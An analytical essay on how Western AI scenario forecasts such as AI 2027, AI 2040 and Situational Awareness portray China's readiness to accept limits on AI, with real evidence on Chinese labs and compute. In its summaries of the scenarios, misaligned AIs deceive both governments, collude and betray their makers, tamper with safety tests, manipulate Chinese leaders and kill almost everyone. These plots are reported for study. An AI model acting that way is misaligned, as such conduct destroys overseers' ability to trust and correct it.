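# How Western AI scenario forecasts portray China's willingness to accept limits on AI

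## What are AI scenario forecasts, and why does China's choice matter in them?

A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of how artificial intelligence (AI) and world politics might develop, presented as plausible rather than certain. Since 2024, a handful of researchers, companies and campaigning institutes, most of them American, have published such stories about advanced AI, along with strategy papers and draft treaties that share much of the same outlook. The stories tend to reach a point where American companies lead, Chinese companies are some months behind, people in Washington have begun to fear the technology, and somebody proposes slowing down. Whether slowing down would help depends on whether China's leaders would accept limits too.

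Rough estimates from one of the draft treaties show how much China's decision matters. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Scher and colleagues also expect that a coalition including both governments could bring in nearly every other country.

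### How scenarios differ from probability forecasts and wargames

A scenario forecast moves forward year by year, then month by month, and at each point the writers give their best guess at what is most likely to happen next. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, described the method this way in August 2026 on a podcast from Lawfare, a legal and security publication. His group produced the best-known example, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). They say they asked themselves "what would happen next" until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again, many times. They concede that much of the result is guesswork.

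A probability forecast gives a numerical answer to a narrower question. Thomas Larsen, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, has 2030 as his median date for AI that outdoes the best humans at everything, meaning he thinks it is as likely to arrive before that year as after it. Anyone can score such a forecast later. A scenario is harder to score because it combines many claims, and the details that make it vivid also make the whole story less likely. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole story has about an 11 per cent chance of coming true. So even if a scenario in which Beijing signs a deal is its authors' best guess, readers can't tell from it how probable they think a refusal is.

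In a wargame, several people play governments and companies and make decisions against one another, so no single author controls the plot. The AI Futures Project also runs one, a tabletop exercise that it offers to outside groups on its *About Us* page. Games can surprise their designers in a way that stories seldom do, but the person playing Beijing is still guessing how it would act.

Officials read these forecasts. US Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts its total readership in the millions. The British government has published its own scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030*, to help policymakers plan. CFG's *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios from a European think tank, gives the usual rationale, which is that policymakers can test a proposed policy against several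 different futures and keep the parts that work in most of them. Kokotajlo makes a similar case for what his group calls "scenario scrutiny". He argues that many ambitious plans for AI prove unworkable once somebody works out month by month what carrying them out would involve. But a reader who relies on a scenario's portrayal of China also inherits its mistakes, and a mistake about whether China would sign an agreement could lead Washington to pass up a deal or to count on one that never comes.

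### Superintelligence, compute and export controls

Most of the stories are about two levels of AI that lie at or beyond the edge of what exists. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system able to do nearly all the mental work people do. Kokotajlo calls the term deliberately vague, and people already dispute whether the models of 2026 qualify. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every mental task, and nobody has built it. (Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" for AI in general, which makes some official American statements easy to misread.)

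In nearly all of these works, automated research connects the two levels. Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, they speed up the development of their successors, and a lead of a few months could turn into a very large one. The same process could end in loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Kokotajlo ranks loss of control first among the dangers of superintelligence, ahead of concentrated power and a third world war. The remedy that involves China is a slowdown, a deliberate reduction in the pace at which the most capable AI develops.

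Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI. They measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Kokotajlo and colleagues use a figure of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The compute gap is the difference between the compute available to American and Chinese developers. It exists partly because of American export controls, which restrict the sale abroad of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. In *AI 2027*, smuggled, older and Chinese-made chips give China about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute by mid-2026.

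### Forecasts, advocacy and draft treaties

Works in this literature make different kinds of claims about China, even though they look similar, so evidence against one doesn't necessarily count against the others.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a forecast in the strict sense. In the ending written first, the race continues. A more hopeful branch, added later, starts from roughly the same point. In early 2026 the group behind it published a variation, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, in which the leading American company has two strong domestic rivals, each one month behind. Beijing's actions in these texts are predictions of what it would plausibly do, and events can show them wrong.

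*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), an older work, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", predicted some form of US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and urged the "free world" to stay ahead of China. Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on the OpenAI team responsible for controlling superintelligent systems and had since founded an investment firm focused on AGI (Axios, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024).

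In March 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that rival states will deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the situation. This kind of deterrence does not require China to sign an agreement.

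In *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (May 2026), the AI company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with Chinese developers, argues for protecting the American lead. It contrasts two futures that depend on whether Washington tightens export controls. In Anthropic's view, tightening them could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months and would also offer the best prospects for talking to China about safety.

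*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of July 2026, is a recommendation written in the form of a forecast. In it, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement describes the plot as "what we think should happen, not what will happen". That disclaimer applies less to China than to the US. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed to the new scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the scenario assumes a wise US government but requires its rivals to behave believably. China's consent is therefore still a claim about the real China. Kokotajlo has said he may regret that almost nothing important happens in the plot before the deal, because he now thinks China would be more likely to agree if the US had first put a good version of the rules into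 force at home.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, wants a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its research considers four possible government responses to AI and finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all but one, which is to build an "off switch" and then probably use it. Two of MIRI's best-known figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and part of the book is a story about a fictional AI that escapes its makers. The book's website includes *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, and Scher and colleagues, who belong to MIRI's governance team, followed with a proposed agreement in November 2025. These drafts set out what Beijing would have to sign but do not predict that it would, and Scher and colleagues state that the political will does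 not yet exist.

### Four kinds of limits

"Limiting AI" can mean at least four things, and they ask very different amounts of a government.

Rules on use govern how people apply AI, however powerful it is. For example, in November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Incident-reporting rules require developers or states to tell others when something goes wrong. For instance, the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

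Caps on capability or pace limit how capable AI systems may become or how fast they may improve. In *AI 2040*, both countries work under a shared ceiling, raise it together, and pause in the mid-2030s, when their systems are about as capable as the most gifted humans.

Caps on computing power restrict chips or the size of training runs. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. GPT-4 used about twenty times the permitted maximum, and R1, the model that made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous in January 2025, used about four times. An article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, suggests a threshold of roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP for deciding which systems international rules should cover. That threshold is at least a hundred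 times higher than Scher and colleagues' cap, and would not by itself ban anything.

A government's consent to one of these limits is weak evidence that it would accept another, because the limits demand such different things. A pledge about nuclear launch decisions requires no inspectors and takes away nothing that either government is known to want. Incident reports expose embarrassing failures but don't restrict development. A ceiling on capability stops companies from building and selling systems they otherwise could, and someone has to measure where the ceiling lies. A cap on compute requires a government to count chips and let foreigners check the count. Governments may also differ over which limits are hardest to accept. A government that trails its rival might welcome a ceiling that holds the rival back, yet refuse incident reports that reveal its own weaknesses.

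The heavier limits depend on verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Most proposals start with chips, because training the most advanced AI takes thousands of them and they are expensive, specialised and made in few places. Under *AI 2040*'s plan, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move them all into data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. *AI 2040* estimates that this would find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous physical access at first, and would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading Nvidia chip, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025.

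### How China is governed

In China the Communist Party has authority over the state. Xi Jinping, its General Secretary since 2012, leads the Politburo, which had 24 members when the Party last chose it in 2022, and the seven-member Standing Committee within it. This Party leadership makes the largest decisions. Xi is also state president and chairs the commission that commands the armed forces. The State Council, the cabinet led by Premier Li Qiang, carries out policy through the ministries. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs represents China in AI diplomacy, while the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees much of the technology sector. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates chatbots, is both a Party office and a state agency. A diplomat can therefore endorse a principle at the United Nations before the Party leadership has decided whether to impose limits on Chinese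 companies.

### The assumptions behind a deal

For a deal on the heavier limits to come about as the scenarios describe, several things have to be true of Beijing. Four assumptions do most of the work, though no single scenario depends equally on all of them:

1. China merges its leading AI labs into one national project, which a single authority could then hold to an agreement. This belongs chiefly to *AI 2027*; in *AI 2040* Alibaba and DeepSeek go on as separate companies.
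2. China's leader grasps what is at stake, and sees enough danger in advanced AI to give something up.
3. The compute gap leaves China losing the race, so that an enforced tie looks like a gain.
4. Beijing trusts verification enough to sign, and to admit inspectors to its own data centres.

Each of them is open to mirror-imaging, the analyst's error of assuming that a foreign decision-maker reasons and values things as the analyst would.

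## What do the main scenarios say Beijing wants and fears?

In *AI 2027*, China's leaders want a treaty before the American government does, and Washington repeatedly turns them down. This is easy to overlook because Kokotajlo and colleagues set most of the action in San Francisco and Washington and give Beijing's reasoning only a few paragraphs at a time. Other scenarios also start with China short of chips and some months behind, but in them it threatens war, invades Taiwan or refuses a deal until it has plainly lost. This section compares the scenarios by who decides in Beijing, what they know, what they fear, what moves them towards a deal, what they ask for, and whether they keep to it.

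### From "China Wakes Up" to a treaty offer

In *AI 2027*, an unnamed General Secretary decides China's AI policy, and at first he is reluctant to join the race to AGI. He would rather build up manufacturing, and he distrusts software companies. In a chapter dated mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", hawks in the Party convince him that he can no longer ignore the race. China then has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute, equivalent to three million H100 chips. Its leading company, the fictional DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain, the fictional American leader. The General Secretary begins merging China's AI research into one collective under DeepCent and orders a huge data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Other Party members talk about blockading or invading Taiwan.

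Beijing gets much of its information from spies. In February 2027 they help steal the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model at the time. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. One last spy passes on the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 before American wiretaps end the leak in August. For months, China's leaders know more about OpenBrain's best models than America's allies do.

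Chinese leaders have reason to be alarmed by what they know. By August 2027 China's stock of chips has nearly tripled in a year, to roughly eight million H100 equivalents, but its share of the world's compute has slipped to 10 per cent. OpenBrain alone has 20 per cent, and all American companies together have 70. In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI speeds up algorithmic progress 10-fold in China and 25-fold in America. DeepCent is only two calendar months behind, but if both sides held those speeds for one more month, the American lead would grow by as much progress as researchers would make in fifteen months without AI.

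AI 2027 infers from this that China's fear of losing gives it "a natural interest in an arms control treaty". China's leaders fear that a small gap in AI now will become a critical military gap later, and nobody in Beijing has yet raised the danger of AI itself. They are also discussing options other than a treaty. The hawks want action against Taiwan, where TSMC produces more than 80 per cent of American AI chips. Even the doves want to steal OpenBrain's weights again, perhaps by getting people inside a data centre.

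China's approaches to American diplomats "lead nowhere" because officials in Washington would rather extend their lead. The scenario doesn't specify what Beijing offered, which leaves a gap in the argument. A country that is losing gains from any pause that binds its rival, but it may still be unwilling to open its own data centres or give up its own programme. Kokotajlo and colleagues treat the wish for a treaty as natural and don't argue here that China would accept such terms to get one.

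### How the two endings bring Beijing to terms

In the race ending, DeepCent is three months behind by November 2027, and the General Secretary understands that sufficiently advanced AI would let the United States bring down his government. Chinese safety researchers have also shown him evidence that such systems may be misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their makers never intended, and he is "genuinely scared". He offers "unprecedented concessions" in return for a treaty to pause. In this plot, the fear of losing is enough to make China seek a deal, and the fear of AI comes later and makes its leader willing to concede more. OpenBrain's executives ask the President why America should stop when it is winning, and he agrees with them.

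Beijing does get a treaty in 2029, but it protects neither country. By then the leading AI systems in both countries are misaligned and have secretly made a deal with each other, while persuading each country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons. Under the treaty, the two governments agree to end the arms build-up and replace their AIs with a jointly designed system called Consensus-1. Consensus-1 serves the two older AIs, and it kills almost everyone in 2030.

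In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain gives up its most dangerous model for a safer, weaker one and loses its lead. By December 2027 the two sides' systems are about equally capable. China's leaders still want a mutual slowdown, and they consider going to war if they can't get it, because the US government has pooled the country's chips and OpenBrain now has five times DeepCent's compute. They worry more about the gap they expect than about the present one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate, but none of these happens, because neither government wants to be the one that gives in and neither believes that the available technology can prove the other side honest.

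DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned. It can't slow down without falling further behind, so China's leaders persuade themselves to accept a quick fix that seems to work. In June 2028 American diplomats warn that the model's successor, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned too, and say they can prove it if China hands over the weights. The Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse, but agree to run a set of American-designed tests in their own data centres. The tests find nothing wrong, and the Americans suggest that DeepCent-2, which has been running security there, may have tampered with them.

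A month later DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China to the American system, Safer-4, in exchange for a share of the resources in space. The two AIs write a decoy treaty that gives both governments nearly everything they want, and Beijing follows its own AI's advice to sign it. Both countries start replacing their chips with new ones that can run only a treaty-enforcing AI. Around 2030 pro-democracy protests spread through China, the Party's AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them, and a bloodless coup leads to elections.

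The AI Futures Project's 2026 variation, with three strong American companies, follows a similar course with more open threats. Chinese hackers steal Agent-4, and American officials conclude that it is probably misaligned and shut it down. DeepCent's AI encourages Chinese experts to doubt the American test results. China's leaders already think that Washington wants to dominate the world, so they find it easy to believe that the Americans shut down Agent-4 for refusing to help. They still worry enough about sabotage to freeze their own copies. In December 2027 China and Russia warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response, and by the end of the year the main powers have signed a treaty that initially shuts down about 90 per cent of the world's AI compute. Later the AIs again betray the Party, and it falls.

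Kokotajlo finds this upheaval followed by a grand treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", but takes it seriously because similar things often happen in his group's tabletop games.

Across the three plots, China's leaders respond to a warning from Chinese researchers and dismiss warnings from Americans. If the real leadership did the same, it would matter a great deal, because much of the evidence about dangerous AI is likely to come from American companies. But the stories can't show how the real leadership would respond. The successful warning gets one sentence in the race ending. In the other two plots, a misaligned Chinese AI is also misleading the leaders, so readers can't tell how much of the dismissal comes from distrust of Washington and how much from the AI's manipulation.

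The treaties are weak evidence of Beijing's willingness to accept limits, because AIs arrange all three. The overtures of August and November 2027 are better evidence of what the authors think China would choose for itself, but the terms of both are left out. The authors also never have to decide whether Beijing would cheat. China keeps its side of each treaty, and then either nearly everyone dies or the Party loses power, which is what its leader feared when he first asked for a pause.

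### A willing partner

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the scheming AIs have no part in the negotiation. The American president proposes joint regulation and China's government accepts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on how long such deals can last, dates the agreement to 2029 and the pause to 2035.

China consents because the country's leaders hold at once the two fears that the General Secretary develops one after the other in *AI 2027*. According to Astral Codex Ten, China's leaders share American concerns that AI is moving too fast, that it is disrupting society and that nobody can rule out an existential catastrophe. They are also losing, so an enforced tie would benefit them. This explains more fully than *AI 2027* why Beijing might sign, because the shared danger gives its leaders a reason to restrain their own companies as well as America's.

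They also get a lot in return. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, the leading developers on both sides would publish how they train their models, and companies in other countries could catch up. The plan addresses the fear that one side might use the pause to stockpile chips and then break out of the deal. Each government could hold kill switches for data centres that the other built after the deal. Alternatively, the United States could build its new centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war.

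None of this requires Beijing to be trustworthy, because the planners assume that each side will cheat as much as it can and that China will train a military AI on the few chips inspectors fail to find.

The authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent. That estimate covers both Washington and Beijing, so a reader can't tell whether they mainly doubt that an American president would act wisely or that a Chinese leader would be willing. The difference matters for Washington's choices.

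Beijing concedes even more at the end of the plot. Around 2040, once the governments are very certain that their AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over catastrophic decisions, including the launch of nuclear weapons. Astral Codex Ten explains that China's paramount leader would still run the country day to day, but an AI could stop him from launching the missiles. This is hard to reconcile with Xi and Biden's 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, or with the leadership in *AI 2027*, whose worst fear is that its own AI will betray it.

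*Agreements Have a Clock* presents a more abstract version of the same partner. It models the two countries as players in a game who each weigh catastrophe risk, development costs and their share of strategic control. Each player benefits if both show restraint but is exposed if it does so alone. The agreement lasts only as long as each could still respond in time to a secret advance by the other. The model is useful for working out which terms would be stable, but it can't show that China's leaders weigh these considerations as the players do, because it assumes they do.

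Of the main scenarios, MIRI's proposed agreement gives China the most equal role. Scher and colleagues have Washington and Beijing lead the coalition together as the first members of an executive council, with each free to check the other's compliance by its own means. They give the danger of superintelligence as the motive, not China's relative weakness.

### A state that threatens

Hendrycks and colleagues portray Beijing as reasoning like a nuclear strategist. If an American project came close to superintelligence, the United States might be able to use it to dominate China, or its makers might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Since either outcome would threaten China's survival, a rational Chinese government would sabotage the project before either could happen. Beijing would need good intelligence and the means to strike, and it would demand only that the United States hold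 back.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues test this idea in fiction, citing *Superintelligence Strategy* at the point where China considers war over the compute gap. In their story, however, the United States, which is ahead in AI, is also better at sabotage. American cyberattacks, and the precautions they force on DeepCent, slow it by about 25 per cent in December 2027 and 40 per cent by February 2028, while OpenBrain suffers less. China makes vague threats, but the President bets that it won't carry them out and chooses a strategy his AI adviser has labelled "We win, they lose".

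*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by MIRI researchers, includes a story with the opposite result. In early 2026 an American company working with the US government builds an AI that can do almost all remote work. The United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips, and this time nobody steals the model. China's government worries that the Americans will use it to start an intelligence explosion, or runaway AI self-improvement, and threatens a hot war unless American development stops. To avoid a conflict that might go nuclear, Washington signs a "mostly one-directional" agreement under which China checks that American AI is advancing slowly. China has so little compute that there is little to monitor on its side. It might also get benefits such as access to the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains.

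China is a party to this agreement to limit AI but gives up very little. The story shows Beijing imposing limits rather than accepting them.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's researchers set out the assumptions behind the story. They assume that China "will wake up" and respond to American AI development rather than stay passive while the United States builds superintelligence. They add that China might threaten war if it knew Washington was seeking a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo and colleagues use the same image of waking up in their chapter title, and in both works American progress rouses China's leaders.

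Whether a threat produces a deal depends on whether Americans believe it. They do in the MIRI story, but in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* the President doesn't, or not enough. In the AI Futures Project's variation, the White House is tempted to ignore the nuclear warnings until its own AI advises that they are unusually dangerous, because the AIs behind them don't fear retaliation as human leaders would. This advice implies that dismissing the threat might have been rational if humans alone had been in charge in Beijing.

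A trailing China might also attack without making threats first. *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, a reply to *AI 2027*, keeps most of its technical assumptions but changes the politics. China's leaders decide that old and smuggled chips will never let them catch up, and late in 2026 they invade Taiwan, a year or two earlier than planned. TSMC's engineers destroy their own factory, so neither side gets the chips, and the shortage slows AI everywhere. China then puts everything it has into overtaking the United States. Only the last lines mention a treaty, which activists might yet persuade two world leaders to sign. The author doesn't think this is the likeliest future, but the compute gap that makes a treaty attractive in *AI 2027* can just as plausibly lead to an invasion in a scenario.

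### A rival that bargains once it has lost

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that the time for a deal with China is once it is clear that the United States will win the AI race. Before then, he expects China's leaders to grasp the importance of AGI, steal American research and build data centres quickly. He considers an early safety treaty fanciful because two governments that feared superintelligence would also see that a lead of a few months could be decisive, and each would be tempted to break the treaty and race ahead. Under the later deal, China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and an American promise not to interfere in its affairs. He expects China's leaders to agree because they would have no better option.

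In both Aschenbrenner's scenario and *AI 2027*, China negotiates because it is losing, but the two differ on how the United States responds. In Aschenbrenner's, the United States offers generous terms, partly to prevent a last desperate attack. In *AI 2027*, it sees no reason to stop, and the General Secretary's concessions get him nothing. A US promise of non-interference would directly address his fear of regime change, but only if he could believe it from a country that would soon be strong enough to break it.

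Anthropic's 2028 paper also expects more from China if America is well ahead, though it portrays Beijing as more confident. In the paper, the Party as a whole makes the decisions, and it wants to lead the world in AI, automate repression at home and build armed forces that can eventually surpass America's. The worry comes mainly from executives of Chinese AI companies, who say that a chip shortage may leave them further behind. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Another estimate is that the United States would have about eleven times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightens its controls, compared with seven times in *AI 2027*.

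Anthropic gives two reasons why safety talks would go better with a large American lead. First, the lead would give Americans more influence over AI safety in China and help democracies obtain favourable terms. Second, a close race would push companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly, and would make governments reluctant to regulate. The second reason better explains why the leading country could be careful than why the trailing country would be, since a Chinese company one or two years behind would still be in a hurry.

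Anthropic also has only modest talks in mind, in which Chinese AI experts would take part in discussions about shared risks and how to reduce them. If the talks went well, they might lead to common testing methods or incident reports, but those would fall far short of a cap on capability or compute. So even if Anthropic is right about the talks, the paper is weak evidence that an American lead would bring Beijing to accept the heavier limits.

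In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the blogger Friedman argues that two governments can fear the same catastrophe and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sets the thresholds and who inspects sites with military links. This objection applies to both Aschenbrenner and Anthropic. Beijing would see an agreement that preserved a decisive American advantage more as containment enforced by technology than as arms control. Plan A avoids this by giving China access to algorithms and time to catch up, but Friedman thinks these are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. If he is right, terms that attract one government tend to put off the other, so any claim about whether China would sign a deal needs to specify the terms.

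### The portrayals side by side

| Work | Who decides, and what they know | Main fear | What moves Beijing towards a deal | What it seeks or gets | Does it keep the deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, race ending | General Secretary, with spies until August 2027 | Defeat and regime change, then AI itself | Falling behind, plus a warning from Chinese researchers | Seeks a pause and gets a sham peace in 2029 | Yes, but the AIs control it |
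| Kokotajlo and colleagues, slowdown ending | Party leadership, misled by its own AI | An American lead it can never close | America's compute, then its own AI's advice | Seeks a mutual slowdown and gets a decoy treaty | Yes, then loses power |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 variation | Party leadership, with stolen models and a deceptive AI | American domination | Its own nuclear threat and its AI's advice | A halt to AI progress on all sides | Yes, then loses power |
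| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | Chinese government, with a view into American data centres after the deal | Speed, disruption, catastrophe and losing | An American offer of an enforced tie | Open research and time to catch up | Planners assume it hides what it can |
| Aschenbrenner | Party leadership, with stolen research | Defeat | Certainty that America will win | Non-interference and shared benefits | America's lead enforces it |
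| Hendrycks and colleagues | A single rational state, relying on espionage | A rival's success or its loss of control | No deal needed | The rival's restraint | Fear of sabotage replaces a promise |
| Anthropic | The Party as a whole | Too few chips to keep up | A large American lead | Expert talks on safety | Left open |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Chinese government, aware of the American system | An American intelligence explosion | Its own threat of war | Monitoring of America, perhaps shared benefits | It has little to keep |
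| Scher and colleagues | A co-leader of the coalition | Superintelligence itself | A danger it shares with America | An equal place on the council | Each side checks the other |

"China" is at least three different characters in these works. One is a frightened competitor that asks for a treaty while it is still behind and will pay more once it also fears AI. Another is a deterrer that relies on threats or sabotage and accepts few limits of its own. The third is an ambitious rival that sees no reason to bargain until it has lost. (The equal partner in MIRI's draft would be a fourth, but nobody offers it as a forecast.)

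All three versions of Beijing can be short of chips and several months behind, so the compute gap alone can't show which is closest to the real one, but Beijing's behaviour might. We would expect a frightened competitor to be already proposing limits that would bind its own companies, and a deterrer to be warning Washington about particular American projects and demanding to monitor them. We would expect an ambitious rival to be putting its effort into chips and talent while treating offers of restraint as attempts to hold it back.

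## Has China merged its AI labs into one state project?

No. In December 2026 China's leading AI developers are still separate companies with different owners, competing for users, staff and chips. Of the four assumptions behind a deal, this one is the easiest to check, because Kokotajlo and colleagues put dates on it. Starting in mid-2026, their story makes four claims about China:

1. The government sets up a system for AI companies to share what they know. At first they share only ideas, but by the end of 2026 they are sharing model weights and splitting up work between their data centres.
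2. One company, DeepCent, leads the merged effort. The country's best researchers join it over the course of a year, and almost half of China's AI compute works for it from early on.
3. A giant data centre goes up at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with secure housing and offices for the researchers. By February 2027 it draws 2 gigawatts and holds the equivalent of two million H100s.
4. More than 80 per cent of China's new AI chips go to that site, rising above 90 per cent by the end of 2026.

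The merger isn't due to finish until mid-2027, but the sharing, the concentration of chips and the site's power supply should already exist.

### Eight developers and no single leader

Eight companies do most of the work that matters here, and none of them is formally a state enterprise.

| Developer | Who owns or funds it | Best known for |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Grew out of High-Flyer, a trading firm with the same founder, Liang Wenfeng | Cheap models that anyone can download |
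| Alibaba | Shareholders in New York and Hong Kong | Qwen models and cloud computing |
| ByteDance | Founders, staff and private investors, many of them foreign | The Doubao chatbot |
| Tencent | Shareholders in Hong Kong | WeChat and the Hunyuan models |
| Moonshot | Venture investors and Alibaba | Kimi models |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | Shareholders in Hong Kong since January 2026, with earlier money from city governments | GLM models and coding agents |
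| MiniMax | Shareholders in Hong Kong since January 2026 | Models that handle text, sound and video |
| Huawei | Its employees, through a trade-union shareholding | Ascend AI chips and data centres |

These companies disagree about how to reach AGI. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, reports that DeepSeek has bet on mathematics and code, natural language, and models that work with images and sound as well as text. Zhipu treats coding agents as central, while ByteDance and Tencent have put more into "world models", which simulate how an environment will respond to an action. Qian describes this as a bottom-up movement and rejects the comparison with a secret Manhattan Project. A merged project would have to choose among these approaches, or at least decide how many chips each one gets.

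It also isn't obvious which company would lead a merged project. DeepSeek is the most famous abroad, but in July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 made news with a benchmark win, according to *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs* (Yang, 2026). An engineer at a large Chinese technology company, interviewed anonymously for *Topology of "China AI"*, calls DeepSeek a unique case that others can't copy. He describes the industry as seven overlapping circles, including the big technology companies, the start-ups and their investors, and the state-backed research institutes, with DeepSeek in a circle of its own. He says people who belong to more than one circle carry information between them, but coordinated action is weak, so officials step in as brokers and tell companies to stop competing individually and agree on a direction for the next year. This is only one person's account, but it fits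 Qian's. It also slightly supports the scenario, since companies that already look to the state for a common direction might not be shocked to get a stronger one.

China's AI companies do share a great deal, though they don't appear to need an order to do it. Several release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Moonshot, for example, built an earlier Kimi model on a design close to DeepSeek's. But American companies can download the same models, whereas in *AI 2027* the Chinese companies pool secrets to catch up with OpenBrain. The fictional companies also share datasets and work in progress, while real companies tend to publish finished models.

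### Horinger, the nearest thing to the fictional site

The best real comparison for the Tianwan site is a Huawei campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its size for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. They used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on each building, because cooling limits how much power the servers inside can use. Four of the buildings had cooling dense enough for AI chips, and three of those appeared to be running by August 2026. They then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside: about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, which together equal roughly 81,000 H100s. The 90 per cent range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s.

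Horinger has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and about 4 per cent of the fictional site's capacity in February 2027. It will grow slowly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page projects 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028 and mentions a report that the campus could eventually have 50 buildings, but only one new building was under construction in August 2026.

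Horinger is one of China's biggest sites. Cottier and Bye searched the country's main data-centre hubs and found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it, one of them also Huawei's. Their search could have missed a site, but a 2-gigawatt site would need cooling for nearly twelve times the power Horinger now uses, which would be hard to hide from satellites.

Huawei couldn't have filled the Tianwan site anyway. Cottier and Bye rate a 910C at about 0.76 of an H100, so two million H100 equivalents would take around 2.6 million 910Cs. Huawei had sold 907,000 by the end of March 2026. Smuggled Nvidia chips might have covered part of the difference, but not most of it. The main bottleneck for now is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need beside their processors. According to another Epoch AI study, Huawei's output would still be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's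 in 2028 even if it smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of this memory that year. So *AI 2027* may have been wrong about the single site partly because it forecast more chips, which makes the site's absence weaker evidence of what Beijing would have done with them.

### Where the chips go

How China distributes the chips it has is better evidence. Cottier and Bye estimate that by August 2026 Horinger had received about 11 per cent of all the 910Cs sold. Even if the two comparable sites each held as many, the three together would have only a third of the total, far less than four in every five chips going to one place.

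Companies outside the usual list of AI labs also have large computing clusters. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made AI chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats this claim as still needing examination, and describes DeepSeek as having its own computing resources.

Spreading data centres around the country is also government policy. In 2022 Beijing launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a programme that steers data centres towards inland provinces with spare land and power. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counts 14 national supercomputing centres, 633 large data centres and 60 centres built for AI in China in 2023. The programme favours certain regions, but it has several hubs rather than a single national site.

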